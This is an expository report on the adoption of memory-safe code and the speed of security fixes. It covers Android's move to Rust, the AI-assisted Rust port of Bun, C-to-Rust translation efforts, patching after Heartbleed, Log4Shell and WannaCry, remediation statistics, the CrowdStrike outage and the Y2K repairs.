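Programmers wrote most operating systems and browsers in C and C++, which don't stop a program from writing to the wrong part of its memory. Suppose a C program sets aside eight bytes for a user's name, and the next byte in memory records whether that user is an administrator. Somebody enters "Alexandria", which needs ten bytes, plus one to mark where it ends. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the program copies all eleven bytes, and the last three land outside the space for the name. The first of those three, the letter "i", overwrites the administrator record. The program treats anything except zero as a yes, so the user is now an administrator. Attackers can use similar errors to make a program run their own code.

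A Rust program keeps track of each buffer's length. If the compiler detects that a write would fall outside the buffer, it does not build the program. Otherwise, the running program checks the position before writing and stops if it is out of range. An attacker may still be able to crash the program, but can't change the neighbouring data.

Rust's ownership rules prevent programs from using memory that has moved or no longer exists. Every piece of memory has one owner, and Rust frees it when the owner goes away. Other parts of the program can borrow it, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrower might outlast the owner.

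For example, a program might keep a pointer to the last name in a list and then add another name. If the list is full, the program copies it to a larger space and frees the old one. In C++, the pointer still leads to the old space, so writing through it may corrupt whatever is there now. Rust won't compile this program because it changes the list while the pointer is still in use.

Some necessary code can't follow these rules, such as code that controls hardware or calls a library written in C. Rust lets programmers put it in a block marked "unsafe", where they can use raw pointers and call functions that the compiler can't check. Most of Rust's other checks still apply, but the programmer is responsible for whatever the compiler doesn't check, and a mistake can corrupt memory used by the safe code around the block.

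Even Rust's standard library contains memory-safety bugs. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI scanning system to find several, including some that a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger. In some cases, the library's unsafe code relied on other code never failing or on the operating system behaving as expected. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) studies the use of AI agents to audit another weak point, the layers that connect Rust programs to C and C++ libraries.

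### Android's six years

Android is the best-documented case of people moving away from memory-unsafe code at their own pace. Its developers began prioritising memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Google reports that memory errors then fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they fell below 20% in 2025.

The number of memory errors in Android fell along with their share of all vulnerabilities, so the share didn't fall only because other kinds became more common. The number rose slightly in 2023, but Google projected 36 for the whole of 2024. Memory-safe languages may not be the only cause, since Google was also making its C and C++ code safer.

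Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, although Google had changed which languages its programmers used for new code. By 2025, net growth in Rust slightly exceeded net growth in C++ in the code that Google writes for the platform. This comparison excludes Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe. Rust therefore made up about half of new low-level code roughly six years after the policy changed, but a much smaller share of all the code on a phone.

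Android now contains about 5 million lines of Rust. As of November 2025, Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in them, a write past the end of a buffer in an unsafe block, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one case is uncertain, and the Rust code is newer, so researchers have had less time to find its flaws. But even if ten more remain undiscovered, the rate would be about 450 times lower than for C and C++.

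About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Google's data suggest that this code is safer than C, although some people have argued that unsafe Rust could be worse. Vander Stoep suggests that this is because reviewers check these blocks more carefully and programmers keep them small enough to reason about.

Switching to Rust also saves developers work, a benefit that domain owners don't get from signing with DNSSEC. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Differences between the projects could explain part of this, though many of the programmers work in both languages.

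### Why new code matters most

Memory errors fell quickly on Android because vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in older code. Google models the decline as exponential:

d(t) = d₀ × e^(−t/L)

Here d₀ is the density of vulnerabilities in new code, d(t) is the density after t years, and L is the average lifetime of a vulnerability. Google uses 2.5 years for L, based on its own projects. At that value, new code has about 7.4 times (e²) the vulnerability density of five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes from an academic study of open-source software, the ratio is 3.4.

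In an invented example, a company writes a million lines of C++ every year for ten years, and each year's code starts with 100 memory vulnerabilities. With L at 2.5 years, a third of those remaining disappear each year. In the tenth year, the newest code has 100, the code from the year before has 67, and the oldest has about 3, for a total of 298 across all ten years' code.

If the company rewrote the older half of its code, five million lines, it would remove only 36 vulnerabilities, or 12% of the total. If it instead left the old code in place and wrote all new code in Rust, the old code would have 134 vulnerabilities left after two years, a fall of 55%. With the study's longer lifetimes, the two-year fall would be 39%.

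Few companies can change languages quickly, so Google also simulated a gradual change. In the simulation, the codebase doubled every six years, and developers took ten years to move new work to memory-safe languages. The amount of unsafe code kept growing, but the number of vulnerabilities still fell.

The model can only use vulnerabilities that somebody has found, which is an important weakness because researchers may have looked less carefully at old code. If AI finds many old flaws that people missed, L is longer than Google thinks and rewriting old code is worth more. The decline also depends on someone continuing to fix the code, so there is little reason to expect it in an abandoned library or a device that no longer gets updates.

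### Progress elsewhere

Other large projects, including Linux, Windows and the programming tool Git, also add Rust around their existing code, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026).

- **Linux.** The project has accepted Rust since late 2022. Android's first kernel with Rust enabled is based on version 6.12 and includes Google's first production driver in the language.
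- **Windows.** Microsoft began putting Rust into the Windows kernel in 2023, but most of the kernel is still C and C++.
- **Chrome.** Google has replaced the code that reads PNG images, JSON data and web fonts in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. This is old code, but it handles files from any website, so an attacker can easily reach it.
- **Embedded devices.** Google has used Rust in firmware, the software built into hardware, for several years. Firmware has wide powers over a device and often can't use the protections available to ordinary programs.

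Measured across all code, adoption in most of these projects is probably still in the low single digits. But by the reasoning above, the share of new code is a better guide to future vulnerabilities.

In October 2024, the US agencies CISA and the FBI tried to speed up the replacement of memory-unsafe code. They urged makers of critical infrastructure software to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026 for existing products written in unsafe languages. The request was voluntary, and a company can satisfy it by publishing a schedule without having replaced any code. It also excluded products whose makers planned to end support before 2030, although customers may keep using them for years afterwards.

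### How one engineer translated Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser and has about 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it mostly in Zig, which, like C, makes programmers manage memory themselves. The AI company Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner works there and used Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had not yet released, so the company had a commercial interest in the result.

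In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the Bun team kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. The code was 535,496 lines long, excluding comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew it well would need about a year to rewrite it by hand, and would have to stop other work meanwhile, so the team would never have attempted it. With AI, the port took from 3 to 14 May 2026 and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line.

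Sumner asked for a close translation that kept Bun's structure, and left improvements for later. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent three hours with the model writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. The model then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. It translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. At the peak about 64 copies of the model ran at once.
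3. Two further copies checked each change. They saw only the change itself, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to look for faults.
4. None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the copies fixed them one section at a time.
5. The model ran Bun's tests and repaired the code until all of them passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

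The third step caught errors that the compiler could not. In one case, the new code called a C library to close a connection and then freed the memory that described it. The library was still using that memory and would later have freed it a second time. The code compiled because the compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer.

The test suite made the project possible. It has more than 60,000 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. Sumner's team had written the tests in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* concludes that a similar port needs tests this thorough, a motivated engineer who knows the code well, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work.

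Experienced programmers have long advised against rewriting a large program from scratch. Willison (2026) thinks coding agents have weakened the case against it. Bun's example supports this view for well-tested programs, but many old C programs have few tests, and some have no one left who understands them.

### How safe is the result?

In July the Rust version of Bun used the "unsafe" keyword about 13,000 times. These uses covered about 27,000 of its 780,000 lines, or about 4%, a similar share to Android's. Most are single lines that handle a pointer from C++ or call a C library. About a fifth of Bun was C++ before the port, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries, including the engine that runs JavaScript.

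The developer Piirainen argues in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that so many unsafe blocks suggest the port failed to deliver memory safety. This seems too pessimistic. At Google's historical rate for C and C++, the 535,000 lines that Sumner translated would contain about 535 memory vulnerabilities, and the 27,000 lines of unsafe Rust would contain about 27. That would be 95% fewer, even if unsafe Rust is as bad as C. But Google's rate may not apply to Bun, and an attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws.

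Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, makes a better objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He argues that because the tests failed to catch the bugs in the Zig version, they aren't a good reason to trust a million lines that no person had reviewed. Kelley is right that passing tests can't show the translation is correct, but the case for memory safety rests mainly on the compiler, which checks all the safe code whether or not a test covers it. The tests matter more for catching ordinary mistakes and for checking the unsafe blocks.

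Kelley also thinks Bun could have removed its bugs by putting more engineering effort into the Zig code. Sumner writes that the team already tested that code around the clock by feeding it random input, but Kelley writes that the team had told Zig's developers it did no such testing. Kelley also has a stake, since Bun had been a donor to the Zig project and a prominent user of the language.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that ran in every version of the Zig program was left out of the Rust version released to users.

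Another of the 19 shows how Rust can limit the harm from a mistake. The model had left a temporary number in place, which made a list much too short. Large projects filled the list and triggered an old mistake from the Zig code, which tried to write one position past the end of the list. Bun's Zig version had no check for this on Mac and Linux. The Rust version crashed instead of overwriting memory, which was annoying for users but much less useful to an attacker.

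### From translation to release

Bun released the port as a stable version on 20 August, 98 days after Sumner merged it into the main codebase. Sumner had first announced a date of 7 July. In the meantime, the team carried out 11 rounds of AI security review and added more automated testing. The release also contained many new features, so the port didn't cause the whole delay. Still, the translation took about a tenth of the time between the first day of work and the stable release.

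Some people were using the Rust version well before August. Anthropic built it into Claude Code, its programming tool, from 17 June. Startup was 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed any other difference. Prisma, which runs database services, tested the Rust version for a memory leak that had affected the last Zig version. The Zig version passed a limit of 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed below 120 megabytes for 4,096 rounds.

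This is useful evidence from an outside company, but it concerns reliability more than security. A leak wastes memory but doesn't normally let an attacker take control. Rust's automatic clean-up makes leaks less likely, though it doesn't prevent them all.

Bun (2026) reports that version 1.4 fixed over 2,900 issues that had accumulated since 1.3. The next update, 1.4.1, fixed 202 more. A September update repaired two regressions, at least one of which came from 1.4.1 rather than from the Rust port. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) lists another 166 fixes in October. These totals mix old faults with new ones, so they are poor evidence about the quality of the port, but they show that Bun's developers adopted the Rust version and kept working on it. Piirainen worries that people may not be able to keep up, since AI now writes most of the proposed changes and more than 5,000 were waiting in August.

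### Can AI do the same for widely used C code?

In February 2026, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) described a smaller and more cautious port. Kling used AI to translate part of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, a new web browser, into Rust. This part reads a program and prepares it to run. The port produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks and would have taken several months by hand. Kling chose what to translate and guided the AI with hundreds of small requests.

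The new code had to produce the same output as the C++ code, byte for byte. It did so on more than 65,000 tests, with no regressions. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their results. But C++ remains Ladybird's main language, and the developers kept the old version of this component while they gained confidence in the new one.

Sumner's port averaged nearly 50,000 lines a day, compared with Kling's 1,800. Sumner used a newer model and ran dozens of copies at once, while Kling stayed closely involved. Kling's pace may be more typical of maintainers who want to understand the resulting code.

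Google used AI to rewrite giflib, an established C library that reads GIF images, in Rust. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes the rewrite as a way to reduce memory vulnerabilities. The team fed large numbers of generated inputs to the old and new versions and looked for differences, a method called differential fuzzing. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) adds that the Rust version kept the library's speed, but that the translation still needed human oversight. Even an old image library is a sensible target because it opens files from strangers.

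The most widely used C program that AI has translated is probably curl, which transfers data over the internet and is built into phones, cars and televisions. Two Rust versions appeared in the second half of 2026, one of which cost $8,600, according to its developer. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026), who leads the original project, finds the rewrites fascinating but is not very impressed. Stenberg points out that AI models had trained on curl's code for years and had thousands of test cases to check against. "Writing code once was never the issue", Stenberg writes, because curl is the product of many years of decisions and user feedback.

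Neither Rust version comes from the curl project, which still maintains curl in C. A company that switched would depend on a new team to respond to security reports and keep up with changes in the C version. Sumner didn't face this problem when he ported Bun, because he created it and could decide to release the port.

### How far is 100 million lines?

Two US initiatives aim at translation on a much larger scale. In 2024, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), which aims to produce software that can turn old C code into Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. This is harder than the line-by-line translation Sumner asked for, because translating C line by line tends to carry over C's patterns and needs more unsafe blocks.

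Researchers have made progress on automatically translating C to Rust but haven't solved the problem. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) covers one demanding kind of program, and the word "mostly" implies that people still have to help. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) addresses another problem, that a translation can pass its tests and still behave differently from the original. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, is funding a three-year PhD on automatically translating hundreds of thousands of lines of code, according to Rudra (2026), in *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*. The length of the PhD suggests that Canonical doesn't expect a solution within the next year.

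The other initiative is the Great Refactor, which the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed in 2025. A dedicated organisation would use AI to make 100 million lines of important open-source code memory-safe by 2030. That is about 187 times the size of Bun's Zig code, so finishing by the end of 2029 would require about five ports the size of Bun's every month from December 2026.

The AI itself would be affordable. At Bun's price per line, translating the Great Refactor's target of 100 million lines would cost about $31 million, and prices are falling. AI can also already produce Rust in large volumes. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes an 800,000-line port, though it doesn't necessarily count as replacing memory-unsafe code. Bun and Ladybird together come to about 560,000 lines, or 0.6% of the target, and neither is the kind of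 old C library that the proposal mainly covers.

The slower parts are likely to be writing tests for old libraries and persuading their maintainers to take responsibility for the new code. AI could help a lot with the tests, but it can't make a volunteer accept 100,000 lines in a language they don't know. An organisation could pay people to maintain the result instead. Translating the most exposed code first would bring most of the benefit early. The decay model suggests starting with code that is recent or changes often, and Google's choices in Chrome suggest starting with code that reads untrusted files.

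### Who installs it?

The company that chooses an operating system's default software can put rewritten code on many machines, as Canonical did with Ubuntu. Volunteers had spent years rewriting Ubuntu's basic command-line tools in Rust, mostly by hand. Canonical then made the Rust versions the default, so users get them with a normal system upgrade. Since Ubuntu 26.10, these have included the commands that copy, move and delete files. Botmonster Tech counts 44 security advisories for the Rust tools, none of them for memory errors. Rust apparently prevented those errors, but it can't prevent other programming mistakes, such as a command that deletes the wrong file.

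Nobody has that kind of control over curl. If the project switched to Rust tomorrow, Linux distributors could pass the new version on to many servers fairly quickly. But the copies inside cars and televisions would stay in C until each manufacturer built, tested and sent out an update, and many older models no longer get updates.

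## How fast do fixes spread in an emergency or before a fixed deadline?

In an emergency, the largest websites can install a fix within two days, and operators overall tend to fix the first half of affected systems within about three weeks. The last tenth can take a year or more. Most of the rollouts described so far were less urgent; a business can keep running without adopting IPv6, for example. Emergencies and fixed deadlines are therefore better evidence of how fast people can repair the world's systems when they really try.

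### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014, the developers of OpenSSL disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed and released a fix. A computer can send an OpenSSL server a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection still works. The message includes a number giving its length, and OpenSSL didn't check that this number was correct. If an attacker sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned that byte followed by whatever came next in its memory. That memory could include passwords or the secret key behind the site's certificate.

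*The Matter of Heartbleed* estimates that 24–55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. Within a day, all but five of the top 100 sites were safe, and within two days all of the top 500 were. Google had found the flaw in March and fixed its own servers, and Cloudflare got a private warning a week before the announcement, but Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu found out when the public did.

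Two days after the announcement, 11.5% of HTTPS sites in the top million were still vulnerable, so operators had already fixed roughly half to four-fifths of the affected sites. By 4 June, 3.1% were still vulnerable, or roughly 6–13% of the sites affected at the start. Operators made almost all of these fixes in the first two weeks.

A few hosting companies had a large effect on how many servers stayed vulnerable. Ten networks held more than half of the servers still vulnerable after two days. When several of them patched on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all public HTTPS servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. They could presumably have patched two weeks earlier.

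Patching didn't help if an attacker had already copied the site's secret key. The owner also had to get a new certificate with a new key and cancel the old one. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, 73% patched within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that replaced them, 14% kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) found that cancellations dropped sharply at weekends, even right after the bug was announced. People were doing this work by hand, and Let's Encrypt didn't yet exist to automate it.

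Some owners didn't know they had unpatched servers. Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues began contacting the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable machines in two waves. Operators in the first wave patched 47% more often than those who hadn't yet been contacted. The researchers also found 74 kinds of vulnerable devices and software packages, including printers, security cameras and a pizza shop's till. Emailing the owners of these is less likely to help, because they may have to wait for the manufacturer to release an update.

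### Log4Shell and WannaCry

Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021, was harder to fix because many operators didn't know whether their systems used Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep a record of events. If a recorded message contained text in a certain format, Log4j would contact an address in the text and could run code it found there. An attacker could take over a server by typing one line into a login box, if the program behind it used Log4j to record failed logins.

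Programmers had built Log4j into thousands of software packages. Splunk's *A Case Study in Vulnerability Prioritization* notes that organisations struggled to find their copies, because software doesn't always come with a list of its open-source components. If a hospital's booking system includes a reporting tool that includes Log4j, the hospital can't install a fix until the tool's maker releases a new version and the booking system's maker builds it in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the incident, reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 16 years of work for one person. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain for "perhaps a decade or longer".

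The fix for WannaCry was much easier to find and install, but many organisations hadn't installed it before the attack. Microsoft released the Windows patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool it had obtained from the US National Security Agency, which exploited the flaw that the patch fixed. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, somebody released WannaCry, a program that used the tool to spread between computers, then encrypted their files and demanded a ransom.

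WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The UK's National Audit Office found that it disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, although the health service's IT body had told them to install the patch. Six weeks after WannaCry, the NotPetya attack used the same flaw, alongside other methods, to spread through companies that still hadn't patched.

### How long do fixes take now?

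CISA keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. These are the ones operators have most reason to fix quickly. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) follows more than a billion cases among the security company's customers. Each case is one of these vulnerabilities on one machine.

| Time since CISA listed the vulnerability | Still open, 2022 | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 |
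| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 61.5% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 days | 44.6% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 days | 32.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 days | 25.8% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 days | 18.0% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Operators had fixed half of the cases after about two and a half weeks and 90% after about nine months (both times are interpolated from the 2025 figures). Fixing then almost stopped, with the open share falling only from 9.7% to 9.0% over the last 12 weeks of the year. At that rate, fixing the remaining 47 million cases would take another three years.

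These customers pay for software that finds their unpatched machines, so organisations without it probably do worse. Qualys also sells automated patching, which it recommends as the solution.

Remediation got faster until 2024 and then slower. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes the slowdown to a heavier workload. The number of cases rose by 78% in 2025, while the median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days. This explanation is plausible, but the median excludes cases that are still open, so it isn't enough on its own to show that teams were working as fast as before.

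Verizon, the US telecoms company, reports much worse results in its annual study of data breaches, to which Qualys contributes. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Moody's, the credit-rating company, puts the median at 87 days (Poireault, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, 2026).

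Much of the gap between Verizon's 26% and the 91% of cases that Qualys's customers closed is probably due to Verizon counting only vulnerabilities that an organisation had fully fixed. Missing a single machine means the vulnerability doesn't count as fixed. If each machine independently had a 91% chance of getting the patch, an organisation with 14 affected machines would patch all of them only 27% of the time. The stricter measure is arguably better for security, because an attacker may need only one machine to get into the network.

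At their best, organisations fix 30–40% of cases in the first week after detecting them, and that range has barely changed in four years. Operators of the 500 largest websites fixed Heartbleed in two days, so the limit comes from how most organisations approve, test and schedule patches. The conclusion that "we have reached the speed of light", which Alex Pinto, lead author on Verizon's study, gives in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, therefore seems too strong. But Heartbleed was a single flaw that had everyone's attention. The median organisation faced 16 vulnerabilities from CISA's catalogue in 2025, and a company can't treat that many as emergencies of that size in a year without dropping other work.

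### How soon do attackers start?

Attackers often exploit a flaw before most operators have patched it, and sometimes before a patch exists. Google's analysts calculate that the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, so the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

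A few very early attacks can make the average negative even if attackers usually come after the patch. Qualys lists a Windows flaw that attackers used 182 days before its disclosure. That one case would offset 26 others in which the first attack came a week after disclosure.

Other measures are more mixed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited ones in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. But the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from the security company Rapid7 showing that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure.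 The two companies evidently count different things. VulnCheck's figure includes old vulnerabilities that attackers have only recently started exploiting, which lengthens its median.

Attackers use only a small fraction of all vulnerabilities, so defenders have some room to choose which to fix first. VulnCheck added about 14 vulnerabilities to its list of exploited ones for every 1,000 made public in the first half of 2026. On 10 June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and let them put off the rest. The deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Three days is demanding, given that Qualys's customers had closed less than a third of their cases after seven days.

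### Why phones and browsers are different

Automatic updates remove most of the steps that delay patching elsewhere. A browser maker builds a new version, signs it so that computers can check its source, and sends it to a small share of users. If crash reports don't rise, it sends the update to everyone else. The browser downloads the new version in the background and installs it at the next restart. The user doesn't have to know about the flaw, and losing a browser for a few seconds does little harm.

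Phones work in a similar way if the maker controls the updates and still supports the model. Heartbleed affected only Android 4.1.1, but about a third of Android devices ran some version of 4.1 in 2014, and many of their owners had to wait for a phone manufacturer or mobile network to pass on the fix. Google has since moved parts of Android into components that it can update directly.

Servers often run in-house software, which may depend on a particular version of a database or library. Restarting a server can also interrupt service for every customer. Restarting an office router disconnects the whole office, so somebody has to schedule it, usually at night. According to Qualys, the median time to fix a serious flaw in IOS XE, the software on many of Cisco's routers and switches, was 232 days. Kutscher adds that routers and similar devices usually can't run standard security software, so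 intruders are also hard to notice.

Router fixes don't have to be slow, though. Verizon's 2025 study, quoted by ASIS International, found that organisations had fully fixed about 54% of flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, compared with 38% of all vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue. They had apparently given these devices priority.

Industrial equipment is probably the hardest to fix quickly. A power station or chemical plant may run for months between planned shutdowns, and its control computers can stay in service for decades. The operator may also need the supplier's approval before changing any software, because a faulty update could damage machinery or injure someone.

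### What the CrowdStrike outage taught operators

Operators outside these industries also have good reasons to test an update before installing it. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent files describing new threats. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty file that made computers crash, and crash again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimates that it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

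Many customers had set CrowdStrike's software to stay a version or two behind, so that others would hit any problems first. This didn't help, because the setting applied to new versions of the program but not to the threat files. CrowdStrike now sends out those files in stages too.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites the outage to show why both developers and system administrators have to test patches. It adds that hospitals and utilities also fall behind on security because they have long spent too little on it, compete with richer employers for skilled staff, and depend on old systems. Even companies with plenty of money leave serious vulnerabilities unpatched. In a survey of 1,300 security leaders by Chainguard, which sells pre-patched software, 66% of those at companies with revenue above $1 billion said they knowingly did so at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies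 below $250 million. The larger companies' most common reason was disruption to operations (48%), while 59% of the smaller ones had trouble testing patches (The IT Nerd, 2026, *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*).

Recovery from the outage was surprisingly fast. Technicians had to visit many of the computers and delete the file by hand, but ten days later CrowdStrike reported that the number of Windows machines online was about 99% of what it had been before the outage. That figure includes machines that never crashed, so it somewhat overstates the repair rate. Still, repairing millions of machines in ten days is much faster than normal patching. The crashed computers were hard to overlook because they wouldn't start, whereas an unpatched computer works normally until someone attacks it.

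### The year-2000 repairs

The closest precedent for repairing a whole society's software by a fixed date is the effort to fix the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs would read "00" as 1900. In 2000, a bank's computer could calculate the age of a 1995 loan as minus 95 years.

Some organisations started early, such as the US Social Security Administration in 1989, but most did the bulk of the work between about 1996 and 1999. The research company Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300–600 billion, or roughly twice that in today's money. The US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion.

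A typical organisation went about it like this:

1. It listed its programs and devices and found out which ones handled dates. For old programs this could mean searching for source code that nobody had opened in years.
2. It ranked them by how much harm a failure would do, and fixed the critical ones first.
3. It replaced each program, rewrote it to store four-digit years, or used a shortcut called windowing. With windowing, a program might read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This was cheaper but only postponed the problem.
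4. It set the clocks on test systems forward to see what would happen.
5. It made plans for working without the systems that might still fail.

Outside pressure helped keep this work on schedule. US regulators made listed companies disclose their progress, and a 1998 law protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about their readiness.

The US government's own Y2K progress looks quite different from an S-curve. Agencies reported that about a fifth of their critical systems were ready in May 1997 and half in August 1998. They then reached 92% by the White House's deadline of March 1999, only seven months later, and 99.9% that December. Agencies finished nearly all of the last tenth, usually the slowest part of a rollout, in nine months. They had a list of about 6,000 critical systems, each with an agency accountable for it. The 99.9% excludes tens of thousands of less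 important systems.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though a few failures were serious. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and staff didn't notice until May. Italy, Russia and South Korea had started preparing late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but they had hardly any more trouble. The economist John Quiggin has argued that much of the spending was therefore unnecessary, and points out that small businesses and schools that did little also avoided major problems.

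Defenders of the effort reply that those countries depended less on old mainframe programs and could install products that American companies had already fixed. They add that starting late let those countries copy methods and tools that others had paid to develop. These replies explain much of the difference between countries, but they are less convincing for small businesses within the United States, most of which could probably have waited and repaired whatever broke. Waiting would have been reckless for banks and payment systems, where testers had found real date errors.

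Hardening systems against attackers is more difficult than preparing for Y2K was. Everyone knew the Y2K deadline and knew it could not move, whereas the deadlines for post-quantum encryption rest on guesses about when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption. Programmers preparing for Y2K also knew what kind of mistake to look for, but security flaws come in many forms, and people keep adding new ones.

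The most important difference is that Y2K had no adversary searching for the programs that repair teams had missed. A program with a missed date failed in its own way, often visibly, and its owner could repair it the next morning. With a security flaw, an attacker can scan the internet for unpatched systems and use one to reach others that the owner did patch. Leaving the unimportant tenth of systems until they broke was sensible in 1999, but it is much riskier with security flaws, because an attacker who breaks into an office printer may be able to reach the payroll system on the same network.

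### The first half and the last tenth

Publicity and priority can greatly speed up fixes to the first half of affected systems. Operators fixed at least half of the popular sites with Heartbleed in two days, while fixing half of the systems affected by an ordinary entry in CISA's catalogue took about two and a half weeks in 2025. Most owners in this half know what they run and have staff who can patch it, so they can patch faster if they make it a priority.

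Urgency does much less to speed up fixes for the last tenth of systems. Around a tenth of the affected sites still had Heartbleed after two months, and about a tenth of the cases in Qualys's data were still open after nine months. Either the owners don't know about these systems, the suppliers haven't released an update, or nobody dares to interrupt the jobs the systems do. US agencies did finish fixing their critical systems before 2000, but they had spent years listing them and had someone responsible for each one.

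In most of these cases, a fix already existed when the delay began. OpenSSL released its patch the day it announced Heartbleed, and Microsoft had released its patch almost two months before WannaCry struck. Writing those patches faster would not have protected the hospitals that hadn't installed them.

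## What made the fastest rollouts fast?

Companies drove most of the fastest rollouts, either by changing many systems themselves or by penalizing others that didn't change. They usually acted only when the change would break very little. Government orders with a deadline sped up adoption much less, especially when nobody checked progress afterwards.

### How fast was each one?

The table below compares the six technologies, with extra rows for passkeys and for the two halves of DNSSEC.

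| Technology | Specification | First practical use | On by default | Latest share | 10-to-90 time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-quantum key agreement | August 2024 | October 2022 | March 2024, desktop Chrome | 73% of human traffic to Cloudflare, December 2026 | Under 2 years at first, almost 5 since |
| HTTPS | 2000 | About 1994 | 2014 at Cloudflare, later at many hosts | 95–99% of Chrome page loads since about 2020 | About 5.5 years |
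| Passkeys | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 at Google | 36% of accounts at nine large services, 2025 | Just over 6 years, for Dashlane users with at least one |
| IPv6 | December 1995 | Early 2000s | 2007 in Windows, still not on many networks | 50% of Google's users, March 2026 | About 19 years |
| Optional MFA | Several | Long before 2020 | Never | 2.6% of Twitter accounts, 2021 | About 35 years |
| DNSSEC checking | January 1997 | July 2010 | Only on some networks | 36% of users, 2025 | Over 40 years |
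| DNSSEC signing | January 1997 | July 2010 | Only at some registrars | 7% of domains, 2025 | Not yet at 10% |
| Memory-safe languages | None for Rust | 2015 for Rust | About 2019 for new Android code | About half of new low-level Android code, 2025 | Too few figures |

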